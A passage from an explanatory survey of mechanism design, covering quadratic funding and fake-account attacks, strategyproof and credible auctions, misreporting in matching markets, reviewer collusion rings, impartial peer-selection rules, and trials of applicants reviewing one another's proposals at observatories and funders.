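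The same trick works for terrible projects. If the conversion cost the theorists 1,000, the other two groups could each claim a gain of 1,001 and get the conversion free. An imaging group that managed to register as two groups could do this without the chemists.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule that depends heavily on counting people correctly. A sponsor wants to support public goods but doesn't know which ones people value, so it tops up their donations. A project that receives donations *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets a total of

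*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The sponsor pays the difference between *F* and what the donors gave.

| Donations | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give 1 each | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| One person gives 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One person gives 1 under each of 100 names | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The rule favours many small donations because these suffer most from free-riding. With ordinary donations, people stop giving once another unit of funding is worth less than 1 to them, however much it would help others. Under quadratic funding, an extra unit from donor *i* raises the project's funding by *S*/√*c*ᵢ, where *S* is the sum of the square roots. That is 100 for each of the hundred small donors and 1 for the lone donor. Donor *i* keeps giving until another unit of funding is worth √*c*ᵢ/*S* to them. These fractions add up to 1 across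 all donors, so giving stops when another unit of funding is worth exactly 1 to the whole group, which is where a well-informed planner would stop.

The argument assumes that donors are selfish and ignore the cost to the sponsor. It also assumes that the organiser can tell people apart, and the last row of the table shows what happens when they can't. A sponsor with a limited budget can pay out only a fraction of the amount the formula gives, but this doesn't remove the problem. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with a fraction of one tenth, anyone who poses as more than ten donors to their own project makes a profit, and someone who poses as 20 doubles their money.

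Real accomplices are less reliable than invented ones. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, again with a fraction of one tenth. The project receives $1 million, and each member takes home $10,000, a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, so every member is tempted to cheat. In a single round, this temptation may be enough to break up the cartel, but over repeated rounds members can punish a cheat by excluding them from the next one.

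Charging a fee for each new account only partly protects a vote from people who open many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows why for quadratic voting in blockchain organisations, where a voter's power is the square root of the tokens in their account. If each new account costs $4 to set up, an attacker does best by putting another $4 of tokens in each, which buys two votes for $8. With $8,000, the attacker gets 2,000 votes, while an honest voter who keeps $8,000 in one account gets 89. The attacker's votes also rise in proportion to their money, which the square root was meant to prevent.

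*Concave is the New Linear* replays past votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and estimates that an attacker would need about $75,000 on average to match the honest voters. That is about 1/4,000 of the cost under a rule of one vote per token. The estimate leaves out honest voters who might turn up to resist a visible attack, but it would take a great many of them to close the gap.

### What happened at Gitcoin

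Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, put quadratic funding into practice. Its rounds usually divide a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000, so when one project gets more, the others get less. Gitcoin tries to keep out false accounts by asking users to link social-media accounts and pay some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can receive.

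Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteer round managers for *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, and six said that the rule rewarded popular projects too much. One said that projects with plenty of friends in the blockchain world could "slightly farm the mechanism". Identity checks could not solve this problem, because these friends were real people giving their own money.

Miller and colleagues blame the assumption that donors are selfish. Suppose one project benefits two people, and another benefits one person whose friends all donate out of loyalty. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share of the pool approaches 100%, although it does less good.

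Their repair replaces pairs of donors with pairs of groups. Under ordinary quadratic funding, every pair of donors to a project adds to its subsidy. Under the new version, a pair of groups adds to the subsidy only if each group contains donors who don't belong to the other. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to a project as a group. A hundred accounts that give only to one project are a single group and attract no subsidy. A fraudster can get around this by spreading donations, but has to give real money to other people's projects. The rule also gives less weight to honest donors who independently choose the same projects.

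Between late 2023 and the time of the study, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, and distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight managers thought the rule distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed extra subsidy and campaigning brought in less money. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because Miller and colleagues designed the rule themselves and tested its effect on welfare only in simulations with 25 donors.

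### Honest bidding that doesn't look best

A bidder who values an object at $40 may feel that bidding $50 in a second-price auction improves their chances. They have to work through their rivals' possible bids case by case to see that overbidding can never leave them better off. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, they only have to notice when the price passes $40. Both auctions give the same winner and the same price if bidders are honest.

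*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) turned this difference into a definition. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. When the price in the ascending auction reaches $30, a bidder who values the object at $40 gains at worst nothing by staying in until $40, and quitting also gains nothing. The sealed-bid auction fails the test because an honest bid of $40 might win nothing, while a bid of $50 might win the object for $10. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

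Li tested the idea on 144 students, who bid in groups of four for cash prizes. The closing price came within $2 of the predicted price 31 percentage points more often in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones. In the first five rounds, the average error was $8.04 in sealed-bid auctions and $3.19 in ascending ones. These errors are large, since a winner could expect a profit of only about $4. In the next five rounds, they fell to $4.99 and $1.77.

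The same pattern appeared without bidding. When students submitted ranked lists of four prizes whose cash values they could all see, 36% of games ended differently from the prediction, compared with 7% when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

Part of the benefit may come from presentation. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, cites an experiment in which people bid more honestly in a sealed-bid auction when their screens then played out the bids as a rising price. Li also admits that some obviously dominant strategies are hard to find. For example, a chess player in a winning position has one but may need to look many moves ahead to see it.

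### Applicants who rank their choices dishonestly

Misunderstanding also matters outside the laboratory. Many countries match students to schools or doctors to hospitals by *deferred acceptance*. A computer sends each applicant's name to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, whose names go to their next choices. This continues until there are no more rejections. Applicants lose nothing by listing competitive programmes first, because a programme will drop a weaker applicant for a stronger one whose name arrives later. The procedure is therefore strategyproof for applicants, provided they can list as many programmes as they like.

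American medical graduates get their first jobs through a version of this system. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 of them just after they had submitted their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, each paired with a gift card of a different value, and 23% did not rank them by value. Those students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Some of this gap reflects bad luck, since students who were assigned low test scores in the experiment earned less anyway and also misreported more often.

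*The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* found that psychology applicants in Israel often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. The funding had no conditions, which makes the applicants' real preferences unusually easy to guess. According to *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025), Chilean university applicants tend to leave out courses they have little chance of getting into, even when their lists have room. This does little harm if they judge their chances correctly, but an applicant who is too pessimistic can miss a place.

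Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no obviously strategyproof system exists for matching markets that must be *stable*, meaning that no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Designers of these markets can instead explain the existing system better.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested ways of explaining deferred acceptance to 542 people. Of those who learned the full procedure, 76% could work out its result at the first attempt, but they averaged only 56% on a test of whether they understood that honesty was best. People who had learned almost nothing about the procedure averaged 54%. The most effective explanation left out the procedure and described a menu of prizes, set by other people's reports, from which you get the one you ranked highest. This raised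 the average score to 71%.

Behaviour changed much less. People ranked the prizes honestly 59% of the time after the menu explanation and 48% of the time after almost no explanation. However, those who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test mostly ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds, whatever explanation they had received.

*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues that some students may misreport their preferences deliberately, rather than by mistake, because they dread disappointment. An applicant who expects a school to reject them can soften the blow by not ranking it first. Explaining the rules better would not change this applicant's mind, because they want to avoid disappointment, which the standard model leaves out. Researchers also have goals that the model omits. For example, an author may care more about a quick decision than a fair one.

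### Whether the designer keeps to the rules

Participants sometimes have good reason to doubt what a designer tells them. The organizers of the American residency match once told applicants that honest ranking was in their interest, which was false under the algorithm then in use. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes.

A designer can also cheat. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, consider a bidder who offers $100 in a second-price auction and is charged $99. Someone else may have bid $99, or the seller may have invented that bid. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

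Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the seller cannot profit from a deception that no single bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid and would notice being charged more. An ascending auction with a well-chosen minimum price is credible because a seller who invents a higher bid may drive away the only real buyer. They prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible at once, at least when only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. The second-price auction is not credible, the first-price auction is not strategyproof, and the ascending auction lacks the convenience of sealed bids.

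Their definition still assumes that the seller acts alone. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) points out that a seller might secretly offer one bidder a different deal that benefits them both. Even a first-price auction may be open to this.

In practice, sellers may cheat less than they could. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) had laboratory participants play the seller, who saw both bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid. Sellers often broke the rules but usually charged less than the maximum. Buyers bid about 83% of their values, compared with 101% when the experimenters enforced the second-price rule and 74% in a first-price auction. When no rules were stated, both sellers and buyers behaved more as they would in a first-price auction, which suggests that people dislike breaking a rule even when nobody can catch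 them.

Applicants have to trust funders more than bidders have to trust most auctioneers. A rejected applicant normally sees neither the other proposals nor their scores, so even if the funder broke its own rules, the applicant can't rule out that other proposals were better.

### What the designer has to know

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson praised game theory for analysing rules that everyone actually knows, but criticised it for also assuming that everyone knows what the others believe. Under what economists now call the *Wilson doctrine*, a good mechanism should not depend on such assumptions.

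In Myerson's trading example, the mediator called off one sale in six between a keen and a reluctant trader, just enough to keep keen traders honest. That fraction was right only because each trader thought the other was equally likely to be keen or reluctant. A keen trader who thinks the other is 60% likely to be keen expects to make $36.67 by being honest and $40 by lying.

In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied which goals a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about one another. They considered the case where each person's payoff depends only on their own type and the outcome, and the goal specifies one outcome, including any payments, for every combination of types. They showed that a designer can achieve such a goal whatever the participants believe only if honest reporting would be a dominant strategy.

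This kind of safety can mean fewer sales. In Myerson's example, a fixed price of $90 works whatever anyone believes, because both types of seller would accept it and only the keen type of buyer would. But it produces a sale in half of all meetings, while the mediator's more delicate plan produces a sale in two thirds of them.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Computer science conferences have found collusion and false identities in their peer review. Large conferences let reviewers, many of whom are also authors, "bid" for the papers they would like to review. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes a ring at an unnamed conference in artificial intelligence and machine learning. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary, members told one another the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest, and bid for each other's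 work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote glowing reviews and put pressure on reviewers outside the ring. Because conferences often limit how many papers they accept, each paper the ring gets accepted can displace a better one.

Collusion rings are hard to spot from their bids, because honest specialists also bid for one another's papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. When ten colluders bid for all of one another's papers, no algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the real ring by more than 31%.

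Organisers can instead make manipulation less likely to work. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign reviewers without cycles, so that if Ann reviews Ben's paper and Ben reviews Carla's, Carla does not review Ann's. This doesn't stop members of a collusion ring from repaying favours at the next conference.

In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use chance to make bids harder to exploit. Conference software normally scores how well each reviewer suits each paper, partly from the reviewers' bids, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. Their algorithm instead gives every possible pairing a probability, chosen to make the expected total score as high as possible without any probability exceeding a cap. It then draws an assignment at random using those probabilities.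 With a cap of 50%, even a reviewer who bids perfectly to get a particular paper will fail to get it at least half the time.

With a 50% cap on the chance of assigning any reviewer to a given paper, even the best-qualified honest reviewer misses the paper at least half the time. The loss is modest because there is usually another suitable reviewer. On data from past conferences, a 50% cap kept more than 90% of the highest possible total score. OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use, has since built randomised assignment into its software. Martin Saveski and colleagues studied randomised assignment at AAAI 2022, a large artificial intelligence conference, and estimated that it lowered the quality of reviews only slightly.

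The cap works best against small rings. If each paper needs three reviewers and the cap is 50%, six colluders who all look like the best match for a paper will always take all three places. Organisers can also limit the chance that two suspected colluders get the same paper, but Jecmen and colleagues show that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is computationally intractable. They give an efficient method for a simpler case, in which organisers sort reviewers into separate groups, such as institutions, and avoid assigning two from the same group to one paper.

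## Selecting winners when the applicants judge one another

In a small field, the people who know most about a proposal are often competing for the same money. Grant panels traditionally exclude them, so the funder loses some of its best-informed reviewers. If the funder lets applicants review one another instead, each applicant can gain by giving the others low marks, even without colluding with anyone.

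Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are competing for one grant and score one another's proposals out of 10. Their honest scores are:

| Reviewer | Ann's proposal | Ben's proposal | Carla's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | – | 5 |
| Carla | 8 | 7 | – |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Ann should win, but Ben can win the grant by giving her 3 points instead of 8. If Ann expects this and they give each other 0, Ann gets 8 points and Ben gets 7. Carla then wins with 10, although everyone thinks her proposal is the weakest.

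*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 experiment in which people judged one another's art. Competition made their reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers.

### What impartiality requires

A selection rule is *impartial* if applicants cannot change their own chance of being selected by what they report about others. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) defines this for numerical scores. Let *w* be the full table of scores and *p*ᵢ(*w*) the chance that the rule selects applicant *i*. The rule is impartial if *p*ᵢ(*w*) = *p*ᵢ(*w*′) whenever *w* and *w*′ differ only in the scores that *i* gave.

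If applicants care only about winning, an impartial rule is also strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each applicant is known to want only to be selected.

Drawing lots is impartial but ignores what the applicants know about one another. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) asked in *Sum of Us* how much of that knowledge an impartial rule can use. In their model, applicants vote for as many of the others as they like, and the aim is to select the people with the most votes.

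### Why the rule has to use chance

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only applicants and they vote for each other. A rule that doesn't use chance has to pick one of them, say Ann. If Ben withdraws his vote, an impartial rule must still reject him, because his own vote can't affect whether he wins. Ann then wins with no votes, although Ben has one.

Alon and colleagues proved that this problem remains whenever there are fewer grants than applicants, even though having more grants might seem to make it easy to include the only applicant with any votes. An example with two grants and three applicants, Ann, Ben and Carla, shows why. When nobody votes, the rule must leave someone out, say Carla. Now take the four cases in which Carla doesn't vote, and Ann and Ben each either vote for Carla or don't vote. Suppose the rule never rejects the only person with votes.

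- Carla gets a grant in the three cases where she has a vote, and not in the fourth.
- Ann's vote can't affect her own result. For each choice Ben makes, she therefore wins whether she votes or not, or loses either way, so her number of wins over the four cases is even. The same goes for Ben.
- The total number of grants is therefore three plus two even numbers, which is odd. But two grants in each of four cases make eight.

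The contradiction means that no such rule exists. A funder can avoid it by sometimes awarding fewer grants than it has available, or by adding randomness to the rule.

### Splitting the applicants into two groups

Alon and colleagues' solution for a single grant works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each applicant. Heads puts them on the jury, and tails makes them a candidate.
2. Count only the jurors' votes for candidates.
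3. Give the grant to the candidate with the most counted votes, drawing lots if there is a tie.

Jurors can't win and candidates' votes don't count, so no applicant can improve their own chances by lying. But the most popular applicant may lose, either because they are on the jury or because many of their supporters are candidates.

On average, the winner still has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular applicant. That applicant is a candidate half the time, and each of their supporters then has an even chance of being on the jury. So on average a quarter of their votes count, and the winner has at least as many counted votes as they do.

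Suppose four people vote for Dora and nobody else gets a vote. She wins if she is a candidate and at least one of her four supporters is on the jury, which has a probability of 1/2 × 15/16, or about 47%. If she has only one supporter, she needs one coin toss to make her a candidate and another to put her supporter on the jury. Her chance then drops to a quarter, plus a little for winning a tie by luck, so the general guarantee can't be any higher.

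Fischer and Klimm showed in *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) that the guarantee is this low only when the favourite has a single vote. With at least two votes, it rises to 3/8. With ten, it is about 44%, and it approaches one half as the number of votes grows.

### Counting more of the votes

Fischer and Klimm also found a rule that wastes fewer votes. It considers the applicants one at a time, in random order.

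1. The first person in line becomes the provisional winner, with a score of zero.
2. For the next person, count the votes from everyone ahead of them in line except the provisional winner.
3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's score, the newcomer takes over. Their score becomes the number of votes from everyone ahead of them, including the person they have just replaced.
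4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the line. The last provisional winner gets the grant.

This *permutation mechanism* is impartial because it counts a person's vote only once that person can no longer win. Suppose Ann, Ben and Dev vote for Carla, and Carla votes for Dev. If the order is Ann, Ben, Carla, Dev, then Ben replaces Ann with a score of zero, and Carla replaces Ben with a score of two. Dev can't replace Carla, because her vote for him doesn't count while she is winning. Carla loses only if she comes first. She then has no votes, so the next person replaces her, and her vote makes Dev the winner. She therefore wins three times in four, compared with about 45% of the time under the two-group rule.

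The permutation mechanism guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least half as many votes as the favourite, and no impartial rule can guarantee more. When Ann and Ben are the only applicants and vote for each other, at least one of them, say Ann, has no more than an even chance of winning. If Ann withdraws her vote, her chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but she now has the only vote. The winner therefore has at most half a vote on average, while the favourite has one.

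That argument works only if Ann can abstain. If everyone must vote for at least one other person, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12 of the favourite's votes, but no more than 2/3. No impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4. Nicolas Bousquet, Sergey Norin and Adrian Vetta found an impartial rule that comes close to the favourite's total when that total is large, according to Cembrano and colleagues.

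The permutation mechanism processes the votes one person at a time, which makes it harder to keep them anonymous.

### Choosing several winners

Funders usually award more than one grant, but they can't simply repeat a one-winner rule, because an applicant who can't influence their own chance in the first round can still influence which rivals remain in the second.

The group method extends more easily. The funder splits the applicants into several groups at random, gives each group the same number of grants, and picks each group's winners using only votes from the other groups. With more groups, the funder discards fewer votes. Alon and colleagues show that if the number of groups rises suitably with the number of grants, the result approaches what the funder would get by counting every honest vote.

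Equal quotas work badly if most of the good applicants land in the same group. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by letting the reviews set the quotas. Under its rule, *Dollar Partition*, each applicant divides one point among the proposals they review, all from other groups. Each group's share of the grants equals its share of the points, and the highest-scoring proposals in each group win.

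In one example, 18 applicants in three groups of six compete for six grants. Each applicant in groups 2 and 3 divides one point among four people in group 1. Each applicant in group 1 spreads one point across group 2, slightly favouring two of its members.

| Group | Points received | Grants under equal quotas | Grants under Dollar Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
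| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Equal quotas reject two of the four people whom groups 2 and 3 support, and fund two people in group 3 whom nobody supports. Dollar Partition funds the four favourites in group 1 and the two in group 2. It is still impartial because applicants can't give points to their own group, so they can't change its share.

The shares are rarely whole numbers. If two groups each deserve 1.5 grants, a lottery decides which of them gets two. Aziz and colleagues prove that no fixed way of rounding the shares can always award exactly the right number of grants and stay impartial. The rule can also give too many grants to a weak group with one outstanding member, whose points may win grants for the others.

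In *Impartial Peer Review*, Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues proposed *Credible Subset*, a rule that needs no groups. Each applicant reviews *m* proposals, and the funder has *k* grants.

1. Put the *k* proposals with the highest scores in a pool.
2. Add every proposal whose author would have made the top *k* by giving zero to everything they reviewed. There are at most *m* of these.
3. With a probability equal to the size of the pool divided by *k* + *m*, draw *k* winners from the pool at random. Otherwise, fund nobody.

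Applicants can't get into the pool by marking down rivals, because it already includes everyone who could get in that way. Everyone in the pool has the same chance of a grant, *k*/(*k* + *m*), regardless of the pool's size. With 30 grants (*k*) and seven reviews per applicant (*m*), that chance is 81%. The winners' average total score is then at least 81% of what the top 30 would have had with honest reviews.

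The drawback is that the funder has up to a 19% chance of awarding nothing in this example. If it always awarded all 30 grants, people in a smaller pool would have a better chance, so applicants could try to shrink the pool by marking down others in it. Kurokawa and colleagues point out that the funder could instead award somewhat fewer grants every time. With a pool of 30, giving everyone an 81% chance means awarding 24 or 25 grants.

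Aziz and colleagues compared the rules in simulations with 130 proposals, modelled on a pilot at the US National Science Foundation. On average, Dollar Partition picked 0.5% to 5% more of the top proposals than equal quotas did, and its advantage reached 25% when the split was lopsided. With 30 grants to award, it picked about one more proposal from outside the top group than a simple count of honest scores did, and at most two more. Credible Subset did about as well as the simple count when it funded anyone, but it too often funded nobody.

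These results suggest that a selection method can be impartial with little loss in the quality of the winning proposals. But the simulated reviewers shared the same idea of quality and differed only by random errors, while real reviewers also disagree about what makes a proposal good.

### Papers with several authors

Conferences are harder to divide into groups, because authors often have several papers and papers often have several authors. If Ann wrote one paper with Ben and another with Carla, all three people and both papers must go in the same group. A long enough chain of co-authors could force the whole conference into one group.

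Xu and colleagues checked this on the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference with 489 submissions from 1,417 authors. The papers fell into 253 separate clusters, the largest with 133 papers. Removing the 50 most prolific authors from the pool of reviewers shrank the largest cluster to 18 papers.

The method divides the clusters into two halves, has each half review the other, and ranks the papers in each half separately. It then merges the two rankings in a fixed pattern, so reviewers can't raise their own half's positions. If one half is much stronger, some of its papers will be ranked too low. In a large conference, though, the halves are unlikely to differ much unless quality is related to who writes with whom.

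The method guarantees only a weak form of agreement with the reviewers. If the papers fall into two sets and every reviewer who saw papers from both preferred those in the first, the final ranking must place a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever a reviewer compared the two directly. It cannot always rank one paper above another just because everyone who compared them preferred it, even when all reviewers are honest. If one reviewer prefers paper A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three.

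### The cost in expertise

Splitting a conference also keeps some papers away from the reviewers who know most about them. Suppose three researchers each write one paper and review one. Ann is the only expert on Ben's paper, Ben on Carla's, and Carla on Ann's. Any division into two groups puts two of them together, so one paper can't be reviewed by its expert.

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, call this loss the price of strategyproofness. They assume that each researcher writes one paper and each paper gets *k* reviews. In the worst case, the best split into two groups preserves only (*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1) of the expertise that an unrestricted assignment would provide, which is two thirds with one review per paper and 57% with three. A random split preserves at least half on average.

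At real conferences, splitting the reviewers weakens the match between reviewers and papers much less than in the worst case. Xu and colleagues tested their method on the 911 papers submitted to ICLR 2018, treating all the authors as potential reviewers. They measured expertise by comparing each paper's text with the reviewer's own publications. Splitting the conference reduced the average match from 0.0880 to 0.0782, about 11%. Dhull and colleagues chose their split more carefully, but it still reduced the match by 11.7% on the same conference, compared with 16.8% when they divided the clusters at random. Excluding the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers cut the loss to 8.9%. None of these figures directly measures how much worse the reviews would be, because similar vocabulary is only a rough guide to expertise.

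More groups can remove the loss when each researcher has one paper. With three reviews per paper, each researcher ideally reviews three people and is reviewed by three others. Seven groups are always enough to put each researcher in a different group from those six people, and Dhull and colleagues can make the groups almost equal in size. But the conference must then choose which papers to accept separately within each group, and small groups are more likely to differ in quality by chance.

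### Pairs of friends and careless reviewers

Under an impartial rule, applicants can't improve their own chances by changing their votes, but friends can still help each other by trading votes. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that prevents even pairs from colluding can do hardly any better than a lottery. Suppose 100 people apply for one grant and nobody votes. At least two of them must have a chance of no more than 1/99. If those two then vote for each other, at least one must gain nothing, or they would have a reason to collude. If that person withdraws their own vote, their chance stays the same because the rule is impartial. They are now the only applicant to have received a vote, but their chance is still at most 1/99, compared with 1/100 in a lottery.

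Organisers who suspect particular applicants of colluding can put them in the same group. Under Dollar Partition, members of a group don't review one another and can't change their group's share of the grants, even by working together.

Impartiality also gives applicants no reason to review carefully. An applicant has the same chance of a grant whether they fill in the scores at random or spend a week on them. A funder could improve the chances of careful reviewers, as the National Science Foundation did in its pilot, but then the rule would no longer be impartial. Fischer and Klimm suggest keeping the selection rule impartial and adding separate rewards based on peer prediction, which compares each reviewer's reports with other people's.

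## Trials in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals

Observatories and funders first tried *distributed peer review*, in which the applicants to a call review one another's proposals, mainly because they were running short of reviewers. In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Even at 20 minutes each, they would fill a working week, with several days of meetings to follow. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed handing the work to the applicants:

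1. The observatory sends each applicant *m* proposals from their own sub-field.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order they think the community would choose, not in their own order of preference. Anyone who misses the deadline is out of the competition.
3. A proposal earns *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero. The totals give an overall ranking.
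4. Applicants whose lists closely match the overall ranking move up a few places, and those whose lists match it badly move down.

To measure the match, the observatory takes each of the *m* proposals, finds the difference between its place in the applicant's list and its place in the overall order of those *m*, and adds up the differences. If the sum is *D*, the applicant's score is

*Q* = 1 − *D*/⌊*m*²/2⌋

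where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A perfect match scores 1 and an exact reversal scores 0. Merrifield and Saari suggest rewarding scores above 0.6 and penalising those below 0.3, by up to ten places in a field of 100.

### Why the bonus rewards guessing

Suppose Ann reviews proposals A, B, C and D. She knows that D's risky method works and thinks D is the best of the four, but she expects everyone else to rank them A, B, C, D. If she ranks them D, A, B, C and the others rank them as she expects, D is three places out and the rest are one place out each. Her *Q* is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25, and her own proposal moves down. If she copies the expected order, she scores 1 and her proposal moves up, so the bonus rewards her for hiding what the other reviewers don't know.

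It can also sustain a bad consensus. If applicants expect one another to favour famous universities, each does best by favouring them too, even if nobody thinks those universities deserve it. Merrifield and Saari worried about "conservative mediocrity" and suggested telling all applicants to support exciting, speculative proposals. But Ann would still have to guess which speculative proposals the others find exciting.

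The bonus also leaves applicants tempted to mark down a rival. An applicant ranking eight proposals could move the strongest from first place to sixth, otherwise match the consensus, and still score 0.69, enough for a reward. In Merrifield and Saari's simulations, 5% of reviewers were "evil" and fairly easy to identify from their *Q* scores. But these reviewers reversed their whole list, whereas a sensible cheat would move only the proposals that threatened their own.

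### Telescope time and the first grant pilot

In 2013, the US National Science Foundation had applicants to a sensors programme review one another's proposals. Each applicant ranked seven proposals, and agreeing with the other reviewers improved their own chances. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar pilot in 2016. Neither agency published its results, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), so the pilots provide little evidence about the effect of the bonus for agreement.

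In 2014 the Gemini Observatory asked Canadian applicants to rank one another's proposals, which its usual committee also assessed. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) found some correlation between the two sets of results, but the applicants whom the committee rated highest had not taken part. At ESO, 167 applicants each reviewed eight proposals that were also going through the normal process. They agreed with one another about as often as committee members did, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*. In both trials the usual committees still allocated telescope time, so applicants could not gain by marking down a competitor.

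Applicants to ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, ask for more than seven times the available observing time. ALMA has used distributed peer review for most proposals since 2021 and for nearly all since 2022. Each applicant team names a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals, and the team's own proposal is rejected if the reviews don't arrive. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared about 8,000 proposals reviewed this way with about 12,000 that went to panels in earlier years. The broad patterns were similar. For example, proposals from North America and Europe did better than average under both systems, although East Asian proposals did better under the new system than they had before. Reviewers disagreed widely about individual proposals under both systems, and panel discussion only partly reduced the disagreement.

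ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time as it began having them review one another's proposals, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't separate the effects of the two changes. No proposal went through both the old and new review systems. If a few applicants had unfairly marked down their closest rivals, the averages for whole regions would hardly have changed.

### Evidence that people mark down competitors

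The clearest evidence of unfair marking comes from the laboratory. In the 2016 art experiment mentioned earlier, Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing made the competition for rewards stronger in some groups than in others. Stronger competition made reviews less fair and led to more rejections. The extra rejections did not raise the average quality of the accepted pictures, as judged by outsiders, because reviewers rejected good pictures too.

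When the organiser averages scores, a dishonest applicant does best by giving every competing proposal the lowest mark. The organiser can check for this by comparing the scores applicants give with those of neutral judges. Cheating is harder to detect in rankings because moving one proposal down moves another up. A dishonest applicant has to work out which proposals are close rivals to their own, and may rank a hopeless one first.

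*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2021) presents a statistical test for whether reviewers rank others' work dishonestly to help their own. For each reviewer, the test compares where their own work finishes with where it would finish, on average, if they had ranked the others at random. It adds up these differences, then repeats the calculation many times with the records of who wrote what shuffled. If the rankings help reviewers more under the real records than under nearly all the shuffled ones, somebody is probably cheating. The test can't identify who, and its guarantee against false alarms requires the organiser to assign reviews at random.

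To try out their test for manipulated rankings, Stelmakh and colleagues recruited 55 people from a graduate course for a game with 20 players, each of whom ranked four others. Nearly all the participants manipulated their rankings in every round, but they had been told to, so the results show how people cheat, not how often they would choose to. In the first four rounds, they played against honest computer opponents, and the test detected the cheating in 57% to 100% of trials, depending on the round, when it had a set of impartial rankings for comparison. In the last round, when participants played against one another, the detection rate fell to 9%, partly because that round's assignment of reviews made cheating hard to detect. Without impartial rankings, the test detected cheating in only 1% to 17% of trials, and it would raise a false alarm in up to 5% of trials with honest players. A funder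 that finds no sign of gaming in its own scores therefore can't conclude much from that.

### The Volkswagen Foundation trial

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, put the same proposals through both systems and funded the winners of each. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the trial, which covered a call in the humanities and cultural studies. The foundation received 140 proposals, many from teams, and 323 applicants reviewed four or five each, so every proposal got about ten reviews. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme scores, and selected the top ten.

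Meanwhile, staff cut the 140 proposals to 70, and eight panellists made quick assessments. The panel then discussed 42 proposals and recommended 11. The table shows how many of the applicants' ten choices remained at each stage. The last column shows the number expected to remain if the applicants had chosen ten proposals at random.

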